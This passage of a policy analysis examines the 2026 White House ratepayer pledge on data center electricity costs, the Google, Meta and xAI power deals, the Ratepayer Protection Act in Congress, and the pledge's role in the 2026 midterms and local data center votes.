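Supporters' best argument for the pledge is that it changes proceedings before state commissions, though they do not generally claim that a court could enforce it. A company that signed a promise on camera at the White House to pay for its own power lines will find it awkward to argue in a rate case that households should share the cost. Perkins Coie expects commissions to use the pledge as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign.

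In a related argument, Klaus and MacCarthy think that the signers hoped to make it safe for officials to protect ratepayers while still supporting AI, and that the pledge laid political groundwork for state laws. In principle, a governor no longer has to choose between strict rules and the industry's goodwill. They published their analysis through the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but they still want legislatures to turn the companies' promises into law, with a model tariff that states could copy.

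Industry groups also valued the clarity. According to NetChoice's *Tech Signs the White House’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, communities considering a data center would now know that the company behind it would take responsibility for its power. Amazon's cloud computing chief, Matt Garman, called the commitments "a clear baseline" in Fox Business' *Major tech companies back Trump pledge to pay more*. The Edison Electric Institute said the pledge would help ensure that data centers paid their fair share.

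Rich Powell, head of the Clean Energy Buyers Association, a group for large companies that buy clean power, described the pledge as formalizing something already well under way, according to Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge*. If Powell is right, the companies should find the pledge easy to keep, but it would be hard to credit the pledge with their good behavior. Virginia approved its new rate class months before Trump's speech, and the two deals that executives cited as examples at the signing also predated the pledge.

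### Google's savings in Arkansas

Google's president, Ruth Porat, told Trump that the company's data center in West Memphis, Arkansas, would contribute more than $1 billion to lower other customers' electricity costs. Google (2025) had announced the $4 billion project in October 2025, almost five months before the speech.

The savings figure comes from the utility, Entergy Arkansas. It expects $1.1 billion in net benefits over the life of the contract because Google's payments will spread its fixed costs over more sales, according to T&D World's *Entergy Arkansas Powers Google’s $4 Billion Data Center Investment in Arkansas*. The contract runs for 20 years and the utility has about 730,000 customers, so the average benefit is about $75 per customer per year. That average includes businesses, which use far more power than households. Entergy says bills will be "lower than they otherwise would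 have been," so they could still rise. The utility was asking regulators for higher base rates in 2026, over the objections of Walmart and other businesses.

For months the public could not check how much Google was paying. The *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* sued for the contract and lost. A resident, Jessica Kivell, then obtained documents through a public records request, and the newspaper published the figures at the end of August. Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026) put them at $526 million toward a solar farm and $190 million for transmission upgrades. The solar payment would cover about a third of the project's construction cost, which seems hard to reconcile with a promise to pay in full.

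Entergy replied that the newspaper had made a "serious and careless mathematical error." The $526 million consisted of $443 million in accelerated payments and $83 million in minimum payments, and Google would owe the $83 million every year for 20 years. The total was therefore about $2.1 billion.

Entergy's correction is important, but adding up 20 years of payments overstates what they are worth today. At an interest rate of 7%, the annual payments have a present value of about $880 million. Adding the accelerated payments brings the total to about $1.3 billion, compared with a construction cost of roughly $1.6 billion. The $83 million a year is a minimum, so Google may pay considerably more, and other customers will also receive power from the solar farm. The published figures don't show whether Google is covering its full cost. State regulators and the attorney general can see the whole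 contract, and Entergy says they have reviewed it.

The solar farm is a weaker answer to the pledge's first commitment. It has 600 MW of capacity and a 350 MW battery, and Google's demand will reach 600 MW by October 2029. Solar panels typically produce about a quarter of their maximum output over a year, so the farm alone would supply about a quarter of the electricity the data center could use. Entergy's existing plants would have to provide much of the rest unless Google paid for more generation. Entergy has since announced a larger partnership at the site, in which Google will support further investment and other customers will save at least another $500 million.

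### Meta's savings in Louisiana

Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told Trump that the company had lowered costs for Louisiana ratepayers by an estimated $650 million over 15 years. The figure is a projection for Meta's contract to power its data center in Richland Parish. State regulators approved three gas plants for the project in August 2025. The contract included minimum bills and a guarantee from Meta itself, though critics doubted that these were fully enforceable or sufficient, according to S&P Global.

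Later in March, Meta and Entergy Louisiana announced a second agreement, which they expect to save other customers another $2 billion over 20 years. According to the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026), the savings include lower charges for grid resilience and for storm repairs, with the storm charges falling by about 10% on average. While both agreements are in effect, the savings would average about $130 a year for each of the utility's 1.1 million customers, including businesses.

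Under the second agreement, Meta is to pay for seven more gas plants with over 5,200 MW of capacity, about 240 miles of high-voltage lines, and batteries at three sites. The campus could eventually need 5,000 MW, so the new plants come much closer to matching its demand than the solar farm in Arkansas does. Both Entergy and Meta cited the pledge when they announced the deal. They almost certainly began negotiating before the pledge was signed a few weeks earlier, but it gave them a public standard to measure the deal against.

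The greater risk in Louisiana is that Meta leaves early. Meta sold 80% of the data center to investors and now rents it on a four-year lease from the investment firm Blue Owl, according to *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group. Earthjustice feared that ratepayers would have to pay for the first three gas plants if Meta did not renew the lease. On behalf of two other groups, it asked the state commission to investigate, but the commission declined.

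Meta's guarantee may prevent this, because its obligations to the utility can outlast its lease on the building. But the arrangement shows why the draft compact's clause on leased data centers was useful, since a company can build a data center, sell it and become a tenant without changing how it uses the building.

### xAI's power plant

xAI's promise was the closest to what Trump had described in his speech. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, which was merging with xAI, told him that the company would develop 1,200 MW of its own power as the main source for its supercomputer on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. It would do the same for every additional data center. Shotwell also promised new substations, a very large battery installation and water recycling plants.

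A week after the signing, Mississippi regulators approved 41 gas turbines for xAI with a total capacity of 1,200 MW, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. By the summer, the permanent plant was under construction, and 69 temporary turbines were powering the site. The company agreed with the state to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027, according to *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, which it published under its later name, SpaceXSI.

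In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI for running 27 of those temporary turbines without air permits near a predominantly Black community, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, argues that xAI in effect built a power plant without permission. xAI replies that monitoring shows local air quality meets or exceeds federal standards, and it is adding pollution controls.

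Self-supply on this scale protects neighbors' electricity bills from most of the cost of serving the data center, but it can also pollute their air. The pledge contains no commitment on pollution, so xAI could keep all five of its promises and still lose the lawsuit.

### Opposition to binding rules

Critics accuse the signers of fighting laws that would make them keep their promises. In the week of the signing, Georgia legislators failed to pass a bill that would have kept other customers from paying data centers' costs. Ruddock, who works for the advocacy group Free Press, blames opposition from the data center industry and the utility Georgia Power. She reports that a similar effort in Washington State also ended after heavy industry opposition. In July the consumer attorney Matthew Freedman accused the signers of opposing protections in California, PBS reported.

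Most of the evidence is about the industry as a whole. Every signer except xAI belonged to the Data Center Coalition, but a trade group's position does not show what each member wanted. Freedman's accusation is more serious because it is about the companies that signed. Still, a company can support the principle of paying its own way and think that a particular bill would charge it too much.

Briana Kobor, Google's head of energy market innovation, told a Washington audience that "we absolutely want to pay our fair share." E&E News reported that several technology companies accepted minimum payments in principle as long as the rules did not single out data centers. A rate class for all very large customers, such as Virginia's, would meet that condition and fit the pledge's promise of separate rates, but a law written only for data centers would not meet the condition even if its terms closely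 matched the pledge.

Tax breaks also shift some of a data center's costs to the public, and the pledge does not mention them. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state $1.6 billion in one year, according to Ruddock, and the Data Center Coalition reportedly opposed a budget proposal to end it. Microsoft had promised in January to refuse local tax breaks, but neither the draft compact nor the signed text included that commitment.

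## The pledge in the 2026 midterm campaign

In July 2026, less than four months before the congressional elections, the White House expanded the pledge from seven technology companies to about 200 organizations, and later to more than 300. The House then passed a bill based on it by 417 votes to 3. Democrats still won both houses of Congress on November 3, and voters favored limits on data centers in almost every local contest on the subject.

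### The July expansion

The White House held its second signing event on July 23 and added nearly 200 signatories, according to Merino's *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge to prevent data center costs hitting households* (2026). The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* groups all signatories into governors, technology companies, data center developers, and the utilities, including customer-owned cooperatives, that deliver electricity.

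The five commitments are written for companies that use a lot of power, but utilities have to work out what each data center costs to serve, propose a separate rate and collect the money. Governors promised to carry out the pledge's principles, which in most states means appointing commissioners and signing laws.

No independent developers or utilities had signed the March version. Digital Realty, Equinix, QTS, Vantage and dozens of others have now joined, so the owner of a rented data center is more likely to have made the same promises as its tenant. Ari Peskoe had criticized the absence of utilities in February, and Dominion, Entergy, Exelon and Georgia Power are now on the list. Anthropic said in February that it was joining, but it is not listed.

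The number of signatories is less impressive than it looks. American Electric Power appears eight times, once under its own name and seven times through subsidiaries. The list also includes trade groups such as the American Public Power Association, which cannot set its members' rates.

### Served or protected?

According to the White House, the signatories deliver roughly 80% of the power that American homes and businesses use, "protecting 263 million Americans" when a data center opens nearby. The two figures are consistent, since 263 million is about three-quarters of the population. But the 263 million are people whose utility has signed, and whether that protects them from a price increase depends on how the data center's costs would reach them.

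PSE&G's customers in New Jersey are a good test of the pledge because the utility's parent company signed it. Their bills jumped in June 2025 mainly because of PJM's capacity price, which the utility passes on. Even if PSE&G charged every data center in its territory the full cost of new lines, its customers would still pay more when data centers in Virginia or Ohio pushed up the capacity price. Grid operators such as PJM are not among the four groups, and Constellation, the largest owner of nuclear plants, is not on the list.

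The word "nearby" is also too narrow. Households in Maryland are paying for transmission lines that PJM approved largely because of data centers in Virginia.

In Texas, Oncor, which signed the pledge, delivers electricity to homes around Dallas, but competing retailers sell it. Oncor can therefore help with the delivery charge but does not control the price of the power.

The claim is most accurate where one utility owns the power plants and the lines and its commission has approved a strict large-load tariff, because the utility can then charge a data center most of the cost of serving it. Even there, the protection comes from the tariff and would exist if the utility had never signed anything. The 263 million figure is better understood as the number of people whose utility has made a promise, including many who may never have a data center near them.

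### What the House bill would do

Congress was working on the same problem that week. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) described the two branches as being on "parallel tracks." Two days before the signing event, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52 to 0. Its sponsors were Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat.

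The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lets Congress require state commissions to consider a standard for electricity rates but leaves them free to reject it. Larger cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which usually set their own rates, must also consider it. Under the new standard, data centers would pay 100% of the cost of the generation and transmission upgrades they need, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). They would also provide financial guarantees in advance in case their demand changed after a utility had built for them. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) gives a threshold of 100 megawatts, four times the threshold for Virginia's separate rate class.

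A commission would have to start considering the standard within a year of the bill's enactment and finish within two. Had Trump signed the bill in September 2026, a state could have waited until September 2028 to decide, and its utilities would not have had to write new rates until it did. Some supporters made the bill sound stronger than this. The Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak (2026), a North Dakota Republican, said the bill "directs utilities to protect American families."

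The bill originally covered any customer with a large enough peak demand, including steel mills. Before approving it, the committee limited it to facilities that use power mainly for computing and data storage, and the American Iron and Steel Institute and other groups then dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that the data center industry opposed the late changes. Several technology companies had already objected to rules that single out data centers. Their objection had merit, because a new power line costs the utility the same whether it serves a steel mill or a data center. But data centers account for much of the recent growth in demand, and leaving out the steel industry reduced opposition to the bill.

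### Why almost everyone voted for it

The House passed the bill on September 16 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Every Republican present voted for it. The three votes against came from progressive Democrats: Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois.

The election strongly influenced the timing of the House vote. House Republicans had argued for weeks about how to respond to the backlash against data centers, and those in close races pressed their leaders for a vote. The bill attracted 35 Republican co-sponsors and seven Democratic ones. Inside Elections, a newsletter that rates races, considered Evans's district a toss-up and thought Castor's leaned Republican after Florida redrew its map. *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (Santaliz, 2026) describes passage as giving lawmakers a "tangible response" to an issue inflaming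 the campaign. Republicans in close races could already point to Trump's pledge, so their eagerness for a bill suggests they did not think the pledge was enough.

The bill was also easy to vote for because it only required states to consider the matter. Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, voted for it but called it "imperfect" and promised it was only a beginning. Paul Tonko of New York had told the committee, "We are not doing what this moment demands of us," according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

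Analysts also expected the bill to have little effect. Howland reported ClearView's view that it would "largely reinforce" existing change. That is consistent with the spread of large-load tariffs, which have been approved or proposed in 37 states, so the bill would matter most in the other 13. Allison Clements, a FERC commissioner from 2020 to 2024, told Roll Call that the bill usefully signaled support for what states were doing but would directly change little.

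PURPA requires a commission to hold a public hearing on each standard and explain its decision in writing. The Harvard study found that many data center contract cases received little scrutiny, so a mandatory hearing would at least give consumer advocates a chance to make their case, even in a state whose commission would rather avoid the subject.

### The Senate blocks the bill

The next day, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had his own version of the bill, tried to pass the House's version in the Senate by unanimous consent, but one objection blocked it (Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026)). On September 30, Republicans forced a procedural vote and got 57 of the 60 votes they needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted with them: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire,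 Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia.

John Thune, the Republican leader, said Democrats' only real motive was "the desire to deny Republicans another win in an election year." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers cover their own costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim."

Thune's accusation is plausible, because all but three of the House Democrats who voted had supported the same text two weeks earlier. Schumer's objection is also a fair description of the bill. Democrats who wanted a binding law had some reason to fear that a weak one would let Congress consider the matter closed. They also stood to gain from waiting if they expected to win the election.

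Husted told the Senate that the bill was "the only path that we can take today that will lower electricity prices." It was unlikely to lower them, because a state that adopted the standard would keep some future costs off household bills but would not remove existing ones. The bill had not passed the Senate by early December, and it will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless senators act first.

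### Both parties run against data centers

Democrats and Republicans each tied the other party to data centers. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) looked at the messages that the Democrats' House campaign committee posts online for allied groups to use in their advertising. Those messages mentioned AI or data centers in almost half of the most competitive races. A common claim was that the Republican candidate had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime.

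A super PAC that Trump backed, meanwhile, attacked Democrats for their own links to data centers. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not coordinate with the candidate.)

Castor cited rising electricity prices to argue for the bill she was sponsoring. She said in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026* (Castor, 2026) that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half. Her figure matches the misleading comparison of a January price with an April one; the increase from April to April was 7.3%. She was more careful about data centers, saying only that they "could" send bills higher.

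Trump made things harder for Republicans who wanted to sound tough on the industry. In the week of the House vote he wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and added that only China was happy about it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that he was responding to AI company leaders who had called for slower development and federal legislation. The post did not contradict the pledge, which was always meant to let construction continue, but it would have done little to reassure voters worried about a data center near their homes.

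### Georgia's utility commission, again

The clearest contest over electricity bills was again in Georgia, where two of the five seats on the Public Service Commission were on the ballot. Peter Hubbard, one of the Democrats who won in 2025, defended his seat against Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had beaten. Shelia Edwards, a Democrat, ran against Josh Tolbert for a retiring Republican's seat. Both Democrats won, which gave their party a majority on the commission for the first time in more than 20 years, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026).

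Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races. Pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million supporting Tolbert. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats and argued that gas plants and pipelines were driving up bills.

Georgia Power had tried to calm its customers by freezing its base rates and then lowering bills over the summer, although the average statewide electricity price was still 17.3% higher in August than a year before. That month, the company also announced a deal to supply an OpenAI data center near Savannah that would need 3,200 megawatts. It said the deal would cut a typical customer's bill by $15 a month but refused to explain how (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*).

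The saving is possible in theory. If Georgia Power's 2.3 million customers each paid $15 less a month, they would save about $414 million a year. A 3,200 MW data center running constantly would use about 28 million megawatt-hours a year, so to cover the saving, OpenAI would have to pay roughly $15 per megawatt-hour more than the cost of serving it. A large customer could well pay that much if the utility had little new to build, but 3,200 MW is more than the output of two large nuclear reactors. The copy of the contract that Sanders describes is heavily redacted. Both OpenAI and Georgia Power have signed the pledge, but it does not require them to publish the contract's terms.

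Republicans had blamed their 2025 losses on the election's unusual timing and low turnout. The 2026 result weakens that explanation, because the commission races shared the ballot with those for governor and the Senate, and Democrats still won. But Democrats also took the governorship and did well in almost every other race, so some of Hubbard's and Edwards's voters were probably voting for every Democrat on the ballot. The 2025 vote, with its margins of more than 25 points, is still the better evidence that electricity bills can sway an election by themselves.

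*Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) reports that races for utility regulator attracted millions of dollars in outside money around the country, not just in Georgia, and that Democrats won some of them in Republican states.

### Local votes on data centers

Trump's pledge rested partly on the hope that people would accept data centers if they stopped worrying about their electricity bills. Local votes on data centers were a rough test of this. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures on November 3, and voters sided with limits in 40.

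| What the measure would do | Measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some, such as the largest | 12 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Require a public vote on large projects | 2 | Passed |
| State the community's opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
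| State the community's support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezone or open land for data centers | 5 | Failed |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Only the last result favored developers. Voters in six earlier contests in 2026 had also chosen limits.

Just over half of the November measures, 21 of them, were in Ohio, where electricity prices had risen unusually fast. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction as concerns, but the measures themselves were mostly about land. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, voters will now decide on any development that covers more than 50 acres, needs more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

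A town cannot set electricity rates, so voters angry about their power bills may support a data center ban because it is the only option they have. The ban may not help much with their bills. If a developer moves to the next county on the same grid, the town's residents still pay the higher capacity price and lose the local tax revenue.

Measures reach the ballot where people have organized, and opponents of data centers had organized best, so these places were not a random sample of the country. But voters rejected all 13 measures that would have supported data centers or helped one go ahead.

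### What the polls measured

Polls in the second half of 2026 showed that many people disliked data centers and that few chose a candidate because of them.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts Amherst, late August, 1,000 people | Whether they would oppose an AI data center in their local community | 65% would |
| *New York Times*/Siena, October, nationwide | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% said AI or data centers; 22% said the economy |
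| *New York Times*/Siena, October, battleground states | The same | Under 1% said AI or data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |

In the Massachusetts survey, which Roll Call reported, 52% of Republicans, 71% of independents and 76% of Democrats opposed a local data center. In the Politico poll from around the time of Trump's speech, only 28% opposed new data centers. Opposition probably grew over those months, but the two polls do not prove it, because the earlier question was about data centers in general, and people often accept something in principle that they would oppose near their homes.

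None of these results measures what voters thought of the pledge, and they provide little information about electricity bills. A voter worried mainly about a power bill would probably have told the *Times* that the most important issue was the economy or the cost of living, and would have been counted in the 22%. *Energy affordability tops voter concerns in election set to shake up Congress* (DiGangi, 2026) gave energy costs far more prominence on election day than any of these surveys did.

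### Did electricity prices help Democrats win?

Democrats won more seats than almost anyone had predicted. They took the House easily, and by November 5 ABC News had projected that they would control the Senate (*Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows*, 2026). They picked up Senate seats in states as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an analysis published in the AI newsletter Transformer the morning after the election, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside "certain local races and ballot measures." The polls support this. The case that AI did sway votes relies more on what campaigns did. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the victories at least partly to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and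 technology, and campaigns do not usually keep paying for ads they think are useless. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that favor AI safety rules, argued before the vote that politics is about "stitching together intense voters," so an issue can matter even if few people rank it first.

But Hashim's conclusion is about AI, and a voter can be angry about an electricity bill without connecting it to AI. Hashim and colleagues had suggested a few days earlier that AI fed into wider worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. The main reason to doubt that those bills changed the result is that something else had become much more expensive.

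Gasoline cost 37.4% more in October than a year earlier because of the war with Iran, while electricity had risen by about 5%, according to ABC News' *Ahead of midterms, backlash grows over soaring electricity bills* (2026). At the start of the year, gasoline made up 2.9% of household spending and electricity 2.5%, so gasoline added about 1.1% to the average household's costs and electricity only a little over 0.1%. Gasoline prices are more likely than electricity prices to have helped Democrats win the midterms, which is consistent with Heatmap News' *Gas Prices Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

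Voters' concerns went beyond fuel. About three-quarters described the economy as "not good" or "poor" in the survey ABC News reported, and CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party two years later. Electricity was part of that discontent. It is also politically unusual because every customer gets a monthly bill from a company that public officials regulate, so voters have somebody obvious to blame. That helps explain why the issue was so effective in Georgia's commission races and is so hard to detect in the national results.

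The League of Conservation Voters' *The Energy Election* (2026) goes much further and treats the midterms as a vote for clean energy and lower costs. The group campaigns for candidates who support clean energy, so it has an interest in this interpretation. A Democrat's win in Kansas may have been due to expensive gasoline and an unpopular president rather than support for solar power.

If electricity prices made only a small difference, the pledge could not have saved many Republican seats even if everyone had believed it. It was also badly timed. A power plant that a company agreed to build in March would not open before November, and a promise to prevent future increases would not reverse the ones that had already annoyed households.

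### What Democrats may do with their majority

Pallone, who is likely to become chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, wants much more than the bill he voted for. Before the full committee voted on July 21, he had called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centers. That call overshadowed an earlier voice vote on the bill, according to PYMNTS. *House Committee Advances Data Center Energy Bill*, from the real estate finance group CREFC, warned the group's members in July about what his chairmanship could mean.

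A narrower bill from Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, would require data centers and other very large customers to finance the grid equipment they need in exchange for reliable transmission service. The requirement resembles the pledge's second commitment but would be legally binding. Companies that signed the pledge in good faith should find the bill easier to accept than a moratorium.

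A moratorium would stop new data centers from pushing up capacity prices, the problem that contracts and tariffs handle worst. But it would also give up any savings on other customers' bills from data centers that pay more than they cost to serve, such as the $15 a month that Georgia Power promises. Heinrich's approach would keep those savings possible but leave a region short of power if demand grows faster than plants can open.

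Democrats do not agree on which they want. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect them to divide over AI because so many different kinds of Democrats won. Any federal law also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Hasan Nazar, head of policy at the energy finance company Crux, was more hopeful, telling DiGangi that "energy crises create policy openings."

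The administration has continued to rely on the pledge and on FERC, which still has to decide on the grid operators' proposals.

States could move sooner. Democrats won majorities in at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, their best position since before the 2010 elections. They took both chambers in Arizona and Wisconsin, the Michigan House and the Pennsylvania Senate. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned data center capacity, a figure Hashim quotes.

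In Georgia the new commissioners can act without waiting for a legislature. The commission's 3–2 vote in February left Georgia Power's expansion plan in place, but Democrats will have three of the five seats when Edwards takes office. They have promised lower bills and more clean energy. But some of the new plants may be too far along to cancel cheaply, because somebody would still have to pay for what Georgia Power had already built.
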